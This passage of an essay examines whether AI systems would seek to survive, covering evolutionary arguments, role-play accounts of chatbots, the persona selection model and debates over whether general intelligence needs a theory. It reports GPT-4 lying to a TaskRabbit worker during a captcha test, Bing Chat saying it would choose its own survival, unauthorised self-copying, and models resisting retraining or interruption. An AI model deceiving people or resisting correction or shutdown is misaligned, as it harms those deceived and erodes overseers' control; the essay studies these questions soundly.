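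### Natural selection or breeding?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection already acts on AI systems. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. He argues that AI development meets all three, because developers build many different systems and reuse features of the successful ones. He expects competition to push companies and governments towards the most effective agents, which he thinks will tend to deceive people and seek power.

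Hendrycks uses "selfishness" broadly. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) apply the word to traits that expand the influence of AI systems at people's expense. Hendrycks's examples in TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* include a system that automates a task and leaves someone without a job. Selection for selfishness in this sense is quite plausible, but replacing a clerk is not evidence that a program has a drive to survive.

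Boudry and Friederich grant in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, meaning nobody with foresight decides which individuals reproduce. With AI, people still decide which systems to develop, copy and release. If developers, customers and regulators prefer obliging systems, systems that show signs of selfishness will have fewer successors.

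Competition can even make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, where airlines compete partly on their safety records. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But they warn that a "domesticated" AI system isn't necessarily safe, because an army could breed AI systems to kill just as people have bred dogs to fight.

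Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. He argued that breeding against selfishness could make agents less competitive, and then someone else might build selfish ones and win. He added that an intelligent system might work out what its breeders were looking for and hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with selfish motives to hide must already be selfish, so the hiding can't explain how it became selfish. This is a good answer if selection is the only possible source of selfishness, but not if the system acquired the motive in training or by instrumental reasoning. They accept that their argument doesn't rule out such cases.

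The dispute continued in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about AI systems that can evolve. The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objection to comparing AI with domestic animals, which is that farmers selected for traits that don't affect control, such as the taste of milk, whereas developers select for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what allows people to control animals. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than the best grandmasters and are no harder to control. His example refutes any general law that greater ability brings disobedience. But a chess program considers only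 moves on a board, so it could hardly have found a way to resist its operators.

They also object that anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry says no single breeder was in charge of medieval crops or dogs either, and that breeders with different aims make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in one direction. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders can test only a system's outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders knew nothing of genetics either, which is true, but misjudging a dog does much less harm than missing a catastrophic failure in an AI system.

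Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested how selection affects a population of language-model agents. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents had to solve an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. They all used the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one version, it paid 1 unit for every token, or word fragment, that it wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round, the initial average, lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in the fifth round. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose prompts were altered copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts.

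Over ten runs, average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. One of the later prompts began "You are a silent calculator". The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have been scheming. In a second version, agents paid nothing for tokens but were fined for wrong answers, and accuracy rose to 94%. When the experimenters removed agents at random, accuracy drifted upwards, so the copying process alone doesn't explain the fall to 10%.

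The collapse counts against the comparison with breeding, because people set all the rules and still got a trait that nobody had meant to select for. The model calculates better when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Boudry and Friederich could reply that in the other market, a rule that rewarded accuracy produced it. The experiment did not examine whether usefulness is similarly linked to resisting control, which is the link that would matter here.

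Both sides agree that AI systems would become dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human supervision. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will keep control at first, by deciding which systems get computing resources. Boudry thinks some systems will probably escape such control eventually, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues think the danger may be near, and cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. Attempts to wipe out escaped systems would favour the copies that were best at evading them, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one against computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He acknowledges that humans exterminated several large animals, but expects domesticated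 AI systems to help people fight the escaped ones. That help would depend on how well those systems had been domesticated.

Boudry and Friederich call an AI agent selfish to the extent that its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals. The evolutionary argument gives good reason to think that intelligence alone produces neither that goal nor a wish to dominate. But people can lose control of an agent that has neither, because an agent that needs to keep running only until it finishes a task may still resist an operator who interrupts it. To find out whether present training methods produce such agents, we have to study those methods, since we can't infer this from the evolutionary history of animals.

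## The case that a language model has no self to protect

In February 2023 Bing Chat, Microsoft's new chatbot, reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it "would probably choose my own". Some researchers explain this remark as imitation. Evolution can't explain it, but the model's training texts are full of people talking about themselves, and if a conversation calls for a character who fears death, the model writes what that character would say. On this view, a model that pleads for its survival is playing a character and has no life of its own to lose.

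### Role play and simulation

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a chatbot comes to play a part. Before the user types anything, the surrounding program gives the model a short text describing a helpful assistant, often with some sample dialogue. The model continues this text, so it writes what such an assistant would plausibly say. Each new message adds to the description. A user who keeps bringing up threats and feelings can, perhaps without noticing, move the model into a part its developers never intended.

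Unlike an actor, who studies one role in advance, a language model doesn't settle on a role at all. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and keeps it in mind until the end, whereas a model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object. A plea for survival can vary in the same way. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to a reply in which the machine begs to stay on and 40% to one in which it accepts being shut down. If the user regenerates the reply ten times, the machine will beg in about six replies and accept in about four, although nothing in the model has changed.

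Part of this account comes from *Simulators* (Janus, 2022), an essay by a pseudonymous researcher. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics and its characters to the things those laws govern. The laws apply equally to a man fleeing a fire and to the fire. Likewise, the same model can write a villain and the hero who defeats him. Janus observes that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, doesn't seem to care which character it simulates or whether the scene ends.

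The two accounts differ mainly in purpose. Shanahan and colleagues offer a vocabulary for talking about a chatbot's "beliefs" and "wishes" without taking the words literally, and they take no position on how a model represents its characters internally. Janus makes a claim about what training produces, so objects to calling the model a role-player. A role-player who cared about playing its parts well would have instrumental reasons to stay switched on, improve itself and steer conversations towards easily predicted text. Janus sees no sign of such a player and no reason why training would create one. When a model learns to predict existing text, nobody scores the consequences of what it writes, so nothing teaches it to prefer some consequences over others.

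This is a good argument about models that have only learned to predict text. Both works are mainly about such models, and Shanahan and colleagues warn that further training may make it harder to distinguish the simulator from its characters.

### The captcha story

In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, the science writer Amanda Gefter uses this reasoning to challenge popular stories about AI. Her main example is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television in 2024. In his version, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could solve captchas, the distorted images that websites use to keep out robots. GPT-4 couldn't, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve one. The worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.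 Harari concluded that the model could already manipulate people.

ARC Evals, which ran the test, later released the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*. Its researchers had supplied most of the plan. They set the overall objective as autonomous replication and adaptation, which *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes as acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new challenges. They told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve captchas, that it wanted to use a captcha-solving service called 2Captcha, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, the false name Mary Brown, and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher did the typing and clicking it asked for and described the results in text.

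GPT-4 wrote the job description and offered $20. The worker opened the account, but logging in required another captcha. GPT-4 then wrote that it could delegate solving it to another instance of itself. A researcher replaced that line with a hint that the worker knew how to solve captchas, and GPT-4 went back to the worker. After that, the worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, and GPT-4 lied. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip, but the last captcha had expired by the time it returned to the login page, and the researcher ended the run.

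Harari's version closely follows the one in OpenAI's system card, a document that describes a model's training and failures. OpenAI had left out the prompt and the human help. The published description, which Vice quoted at the time, opens with the model messaging a worker, so a reader would naturally assume that the idea was the model's own. Gefter suspects that companies tell such stories because the stories make a product look powerful. ARC Evals helped the model because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of existing models, and in its later tests it stopped helping agents that got stuck.

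The lie is harder to explain away. Gefter points out that the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor sight, so poor sight was a likely excuse for a woman called Mary Brown. That explains the choice of excuse, but the researchers had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, as the version reprinted by Boing Boing (2023) mentions, and just before the lie it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. Mary Brown would have had no reason to write that, so the character who wrote it is a machine posing as her. ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of its prompts, so outsiders can't rule out that they encouraged concealment, and the false name was already a strong hint to conceal.

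The story is not evidence of a will to survive, because people chose the goal and most of the steps. It does provide some evidence that a model with a goal and tools may deceive someone when doing so helps with the task, even if its instructions don't mention deception.

### What caring about survival would take

Gefter also wrote to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize winner, who had told an audience in 2025 that a chatbot in a shutdown test really didn't want to be shut down. Hinton replied with the instrumental argument, that a system has to survive to achieve whatever goal people have given it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Gefter that people don't work this way. Someone who agrees to fetch you a coffee doesn't first make sure nobody can stop them. She thinks people imagine a survival instinct in chatbots because chatbots use language so well. By comparison, she said, nobody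 worries that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, will protect itself to finish a video. Her comparison works for a chatbot that answers one question, but less well for an agent working through a long task.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, set a stricter requirement. He thinks a machine couldn't care about surviving unless it had a body that, like a living thing, must keep maintaining itself or fall apart. His school, the enactive approach, traces all thinking back to this self-maintenance. A cell constantly rebuilds its own parts, including its membrane, and dies if it stops, so some things are good for it and others bad. Di Paolo imagines a robot that loses any skill it doesn't practise but can overheat when it practises. Such a robot might ask its owner to postpone a job until the next day. A language model has nothing like this at stake. Its answers can lead developers to retrain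 or withdraw it, but it doesn't have to keep producing the right words to avoid falling apart.

Gefter concludes that Hinton's argument fails because, on the enactive view, self-preservation must be the core goal, not a subgoal. That is true of caring in Di Paolo's sense but not of behaviour, since Russell's coffee robot would disable its off-switch without caring about anything. Gefter sees no reason to fear that an AI will develop a will to live and trick people to avoid shutdown, unless people tell it to. This exception is broad, because people give agents goals all the time, and Hinton's argument is about what follows from those goals.

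### Which self would it protect?

A character that wants to survive needs some idea of what it is. People rarely face this problem in practice, because death is a fairly clear event that happens to one body. Shanahan and colleagues list several things a chatbot's character might try to preserve: the hardware, the process that serves all current users, the single conversation, or a saved state that someone could restore later. When they asked GPT-4 what it meant by "I", it answered that the word could refer to one instance or to ChatGPT as a whole. GPT-4 also wrote about "another instance of myself" in the captcha test.

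The weights, the conversation and the character are the most important candidates, and the same event affects them differently.

| | Someone closes the conversation | The developer retrains the model | The developer deletes every copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing changes | New numbers replace the old ones, unless the developer keeps a copy | They are gone |
| One conversation | It stops, but a saved text would allow it to resume | It can resume only with altered weights | It can resume only with a different model |
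| The character | It appears again in the next conversation | It may stay the same, change or disappear | It survives only if another model learns to play it |

If a language model's self is its weights, a copy of the file on a disk preserves it perfectly, even if nobody ever runs it again. A system that wanted to preserve its weights would have no reason to mind the end of a conversation, but it might object to even a small round of helpful retraining. If the self is one conversation, it ends when the conversation does, and self-preservation means keeping the user talking or getting someone to save the text. If the self is a character, it can outlive the weights, because a developer can train a new model to behave in the same way. It can also disappear while the weights stay unchanged, when a user's prompt calls for a different character. To preserve itself, a character would have to protect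 its values and habits from change, much like Bostrom's agent that guards its goal.

These aims can conflict. A character that cared about its values might welcome a successor that shared them, even if the developer then deleted the old weights. A report that a model "tried to save itself" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the model tried to save. This possible conflict counts against the idea of a general survival instinct in language models, but much less against the instrumental argument, since Bostrom already allowed that a copy could take over the task.

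### A character with tools

Even if a chatbot's plea for survival is only role-play, Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this. If the chatbot can send email, post on social media or use a bank account, its role-play has real effects. A user tricked into sending money won't feel better on learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. Shanahan and colleagues think that a chatbot acting out a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a person under serious threat. Mitchell, who rejects the idea that these systems want to survive, also told Gefter that giving them access to a bank account could be catastrophic even if they are only role-playing.

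The role-play view can still change estimates of how large the danger is. Janus calls the characters ephemeral because they can vanish as soon as the scene changes. A character that appears in one strange conversation would have trouble carrying out a plan that takes months, unless it left instructions for later conversations and the model played the same character again. But companies put a lot of work into making a chatbot play one character reliably.

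### How training selects a character

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on conversations between a user and an assistant, a stage called post-training. Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this stage mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model can already play. They call that character the Assistant. Each training example is a clue to what the Assistant is like, so training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it.

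Their best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The model also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though nothing in the training examples mentioned either. This makes sense if the training suggested that the Assistant was malicious. When researchers used the same code but had the user explicitly ask for it to be insecure, so that writing it no longer implied a bad character, the wider change did not appear.

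Measurements of activity inside models also support this view. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o that found a pattern of internal activity that strongly controls this broad misbehaviour and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. They also cite evidence that models have an internal direction that marks out the Assistant even before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals. They acknowledge that researchers may find it easier to interpret patterns that come from human text, which would bias this evidence in favour of their view.

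The persona selection model supports the claim that talk of survival comes from human writing. But it also makes that claim less reassuring, because it gives the Assistant character stable preferences that can guide what the system does. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to predict the Assistant's behaviour from its goals and values, as one would a character in a novel. For example, they expect that an Assistant that dislikes answering harmful questions will also not want its developers to retrain it to answer them. The system could therefore resist correction without having a hidden self behind the character. They also recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, partly because a character that believed people had mistreated it might take revenge.

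Post-training can make the Assistant's preferences affect even text in which it isn't speaking. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would solve a probability puzzle, and if it landed tails, it would work out how to poison a city's water supply. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, the post-trained model usually favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the same model before post-training gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. A neutral simulator of the kind Janus describes should not favour either outcome. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the model itself has acquired the preferences, or that the Assistant's traits now affect how the model writes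 other characters.

### Stories about rogue machines

One of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI, and many of the AIs in its training data are villains. Shanahan and colleagues mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the *Terminator* films and *Ex Machina*, and worry that models will behave like the AIs in them. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a half-sentence about not revealing its secret goal, Claude continued with "making paperclips". Paperclips are the standard goal in stories and arguments about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded an interest in them. Claude had to complete a sentence about an AI with a secret goal, and it used the goal that such an AI usually has.

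That example shows only that a model knows the story. Tice and colleagues (2026), whose results Marks and colleagues report, found better evidence that stories shape behaviour. When they increased the share of text about AI systems behaving badly in the data used for the first stage of training, the finished assistant behaved worse, and more text about AI systems behaving well made it behave better. Anthropic has therefore trained models on invented stories about admirable AIs. Marks and colleagues think this matters most for traits that fiction rarely portrays, such as being comfortable with being turned off or modified. If they are right, a fear of shutdown comes partly from the training data, which developers can change.

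### What reinforcement learning might add

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for the whole view because it scores the consequences of what the model writes, whether or not the text was a likely continuation of anything. Janus said predictive training lacks such a score. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues cited a finding by Perez and colleagues that some training on human feedback made models express more desire for self-preservation, but they still recommended describing this as role play.

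Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character. Marks and colleagues point to programs that started from random weights, saw no human games, and learned to play chess and Go better than any person. They give two reasons to think language models are different. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and reusing a character that can already pursue goals is simpler than building a new mechanism. The evidence on the first point is mixed. One study they cite found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small models seemed to acquire new chess skills.

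Even if reinforcement learning adds something beyond the characters, it need not be a second mind with a secret plan. Marks and colleagues describe a model that developers reward for keeping users engaged. It might learn to switch to whichever character holds the user's attention, so that the whole system pursues engagement even though no character has that goal. They also imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as Bob whenever the subject comes up. This would mislead the user even though neither character lied.

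Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. But they expect the first of their two reasons to weaken as post-training grows, and they are unsure how complete their account is even now. The role-play view is therefore more convincing for a chatbot that says it is afraid to die than for an agent that has spent much of its training on long tasks, where its score depended on whether it finished.

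## The case that general intelligence requires a theory nobody has

Some critics think it is premature to ask what an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would want, because nobody knows how to build one. An AGI could deal with any kind of problem that a person can, including kinds nobody prepared it for. They argue that engineers can't build this ability until somebody explains what it is, and that making language models larger won't produce it by accident.

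Many people also infer that AI poses little danger in the meantime, which is a separate claim that needs its own reasons. AI that falls well short of general intelligence might still be dangerous. Engineers might also build general intelligence without a theory, and would then know very little about what they had made.

### Deutsch on creating explanations

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, is sure that AGI is possible. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can perform any computation that a physical object can. A brain is a physical object, so there must be some program that does what a brain does. But in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Walker, Deutsch adds that a universal computer comes with almost nothing built in, so somebody has to know how to write that program.

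Deutsch thinks this knowledge is missing because most people misunderstand thinking. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists notice a problem, guess at an explanation and then look for faults in the guess, rather than extracting theories from observations. Deutsch's example is a person in 1900 who wonders how to generate all the electricity people will want in 2000. Part of the answer was to use uranium, whose atom hardly anyone had studied. A machine built in 1900 that could not think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power.

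Deutsch concludes that making programs better at specified tasks does not bring us closer to a machine that has ideas its makers didn't foresee. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* lists the points of a talk in which Deutsch called AI, as a kind of program, the opposite of AGI. In a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, Deutsch wrote that the field needed a breakthrough in philosophy, a theory of how brains create explanations.

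Anyone who thinks the brain is a physical object that computes can accept the argument from universality. But the existence of a program doesn't imply that somebody must know how to write it before it can be produced. The developers of a language model don't write the procedures by which it answers questions. Training searches for them automatically, and may find some that nobody on the team could describe. Deutsch therefore needs the further premise that no such search could find the ability to create explanations.

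### Complex systems, and LeCun's case against language models

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith try to supply a premise of that kind in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that to build a machine with human-like intelligence, engineers would need a mathematical model of the system that produces it, meaning the brain and body in their surroundings. That system is complex in the technical sense that it exchanges energy with its environment, its parts change how they interact, and it never settles into a stable pattern. Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can model such a system well enough to run it on a computer, and that machine learning doesn't help because data on the system's past would not be representative of its future. Their claim is stronger than Deutsch's, since it implies that nobody can ever find the missing theory.

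Landgrebe and Smith also concluded that machines would not master human language. ChatGPT came out a few months after their book, and people have since held billions of unscripted conversations with language models. A useful approximation is therefore possible without a model of the speaker's brain, though Landgrebe and Smith can insist that it isn't mastery. Forecasters likewise predict the weather several days ahead, although the atmosphere is also a complex system. Ruling out exact models doesn't establish how capable rough ones can be, and a rough model might be enough to make a system dangerous.

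Yann LeCun has argued that language models in particular will drift away from the right answer because they write one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer stays on course about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 tries. The arithmetic is right, but models do recover. Those that write out a chain of thought often correct their mistakes. If a model corrected 999 of every 1,000 errors, its 10,000-token answer would stay on course about 99% of the time.

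His other main complaint is about the data the models learn from. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly fifty times the amount of text used to train the largest language models. He thinks that text leaves out most of what a child knows about how objects move and what happens when someone pushes them. A system without this knowledge, in his view, can't predict the results of its actions and so can't plan properly. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to found a startup that builds "world models", which learn to predict what will happen next in an environment.

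LeCun thinks the field has the wrong design, and he expects engineers to find the right one by building and training systems. His position gives little support to the view that a theory must come first. It is also less reassuring than it may seem. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, his 2022 paper, proposes a system that predicts the results of possible actions and picks those that minimise a cost function its designers have built in. Such a system is much closer than a chatbot to the machines Omohundro and Russell worry about. LeCun wants designers to build safeguards into the cost function, which reopens his dispute with Russell.

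### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

A claim to have proved the impossibility mathematically comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like system by learning from examples. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source *D*, and each consists of a situation and something a person might do in it. A situation *s* is a string of *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the subset that would be human-like in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that runs an algorithm *A* for which

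Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The algorithm's behaviour must be human-like slightly more often than a random choice would be, and Dr. Ingenia has to succeed only with probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ can be very small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Suppose *n* is 1,000, *d* is 1, and five of 100 possible behaviours are human-like. A random choice is then human-like 5% of the time, so 5.1% is enough for the algorithm, and Dr. Ingenia can fail in 999 attempts out of 1,000.

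Van Rooij and colleagues assume in her favour that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable algorithm exists, that the data contain no errors or bias, and that she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Their result also requires that the programs she searches can express at least simple neural networks, and it relies on the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution.

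The theorem is that her task is still intractable, meaning that no method is guaranteed to complete it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. This matters for large inputs. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰.

The proof works by contradiction, using an artificial puzzle. A solver is given a source of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The solver has to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara, a computer scientist, proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method. The solver could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it many times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If the best program did clearly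 better than chance, a program that predicts every label must exist, and otherwise none does. The method would then solve the puzzle efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human until someone tests it rigorously. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and problem-solving.

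The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that *D* is a source of human behaviour in the story, but in the proof it is the source in the puzzle, which can be any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The theorem therefore shows that every learning method fails on some source, but not that human behaviour is such a source. Computer scientists have long known that some simple functions can't be learned from examples. Human behaviour, however, has a great deal of structure. For instance, the moves people make in chess follow the rules of chess.

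Guerzhoy shows this by applying the same proof to a different task. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. If its labels replace human behaviour in the proof, every step works as before, and the conclusion is that no machine can learn to label the photographs. But a neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

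A defender of the theorem might argue that some human behaviour is impossible to learn, because people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including one that scrambles a message beyond recovery. Guerzhoy answers that the task may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps written on the paper. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the coded message, but that failure would be uninteresting.

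His objection defeats the theorem as a proof about human cognition but, as he notes, doesn't prove the opposite. Whether a method succeeds depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, do well on photographs because their bias suits images. Nobody has shown either that a bias suited to human cognition is out of reach or that engineers will find one. They could look for it by developing a theory of intelligence or by trial and error.

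Even if the theorem did apply to people, it would limit how closely a machine could resemble them. A machine could imitate a person poorly and still find software flaws faster than any person can.

### Building first and understanding later

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that building general intelligence doesn't require a theory of it. Evolution produced human intelligence through a mechanical process, without any understanding, so people should be able to produce intelligence too.

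Deutsch accepts that evolution creates knowledge without understanding it. But he argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that computer programs said to imitate evolution had probably never created any, and that their apparent discoveries came from the programmers. This is harder to believe now that game-playing systems trained from random weights have found strategies that surprised the best human players. A better reply is that evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with. Its success shows that intelligence can arise without a theory, but is almost no guide to whether a company could repeat this within a decade or a century.

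The history of engineering has precedents on both sides. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. In 1824 Sadi Carnot published the first real analysis of how much work heat can do, and the laws of thermodynamics followed around 1850. Engineers had steam engines for more than a century before they had the theory, and the engines prompted people to look for it. With nuclear weapons, the theory came first. No one could have built them by improving dynamite, because they first had to know that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Deutsch in effect thinks general intelligence resembles the bomb, but tinkering may be enough to produce it if it resembles the steam engine.

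The AI researcher Richard Sutton gave evidence for the steam-engine view in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of the subject into machines, and in the long run had lost to general methods that used more computing power. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* similarly puts the scale and richness of a learner's experience first among AI's lessons for the study of the mind. Deutsch could answer that success in each of Sutton's examples can be scored. A program can be trained to win at Go because each game has a clear result, but nobody has a way to score how good an explanation is before somebody has thought of the problem it solves.

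### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Mathematics lies somewhere between a game and a science. It resembles a game with a score because a proof is either valid or invalid, but finding a proof can require ideas that nobody has had before.

During 2026, AI systems found several such ideas. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* discusses an example, found with the AI model Fable, that refuted a long-standing conjecture in algebra. Anyone can check the example quickly, but Tao thought a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies limits on how well efficient programs can approximate the best answers to many practical problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces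 a completely new construction.

These results weaken one of Deutsch's comparisons. When Pinker told him that ChatGPT's poem about electrons seemed pretty creative, Deutsch replied that even a calculator can print a number nobody has seen before. Such a number is worthless in itself, but a new construction that settles a question experts have spent years on is a good guess that survived criticism, much as Popper described. Nobody had to work out how mathematicians have such ideas before building a system that could produce one.

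The results are weaker evidence about explanations of the physical world. The nearest case is OpenAI's proof, also from October, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists already had the theory, so the proof made an existing explanation rigorous but did not offer a new one. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted the proof, also said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

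Landgrebe and Smith can accept these results, because they never denied that machines do well where the rules are fixed. The results are harder to reconcile with the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that problem-solving and reasoning were also out of reach. They could reply that the machines don't solve problems as people do, but then the theorem doesn't limit what machines can achieve.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the physicist David Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's account of gravity. The model could also explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had found the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would convince him the model had general intelligence.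 He said human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and that acting on them is the lesser part.

The mathematics of 2026 falls short of that standard because people had posed the famous problems long before. Radar Digital reported in December that a team of Google DeepMind's agents had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, but even then the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work. The standard is hard to apply, however, because any chatbot will explain why it finds a problem interesting if a user asks. If chatbots are playing characters, that explanation is weak evidence that the chatbot chose anything. Deutsch himself denies that anyone can test for AGI the way they would test software.

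Deutsch's standard for general intelligence depends on where a machine's motives come from, regardless of what it can do. A machine that could prove any theorem and design any weapon on request would still not count as generally intelligent. So even if Deutsch is right that AGI needs a theory nobody has, the absence of AGI in his sense doesn't limit how capable machines will become.

### Would a missing theory keep people safe?

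The simplest argument for safety is that nobody can build AGI without a theory of it, and there will be no catastrophe without AGI. Deutsch comes close to this argument. He told Walker that studying the safety of AGI today is like studying the safety of starships, because nobody knows what technology starships will use and so nobody can know their faults. He regards present-day AI as ordinary technology. With driverless cars, he expects people to argue about how much safer than human drivers the cars should be, and engineers to meet the standard they choose.

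The argument fails if either half of it does. A critic who is 80% sure that training can't produce general intelligence still has to say how likely a disaster is in the 20% of cases where it can. The theory also might not take long to find. If AI can settle questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades, it might also help people work out a theory of intelligence. Deutsch thinks runaway improvement is one of the least plausible parts of the story of doom, because a machine would have to do experiments to get better hardware, and these take time. That does limit how fast hardware can improve, but the objection is weaker for software, where an experiment can consist of running another program.

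Deutsch hopes that an AGI would be a person. He thinks a creative machine can't also be an obedient one, because its makers would have to rule out some ideas in advance, and the solution might be among them. Pinker replied that this is a reason to leave a machine's knowledge unrestricted, and asked why its goals should be unrestricted too. He argued that a machine could look for a new cure or a new melody without craving freedom. Deutsch answered that a creative system needs values to choose between lines of inquiry, such as steam or solar power, and that it will eventually reach a dead end if it can't revise those values.

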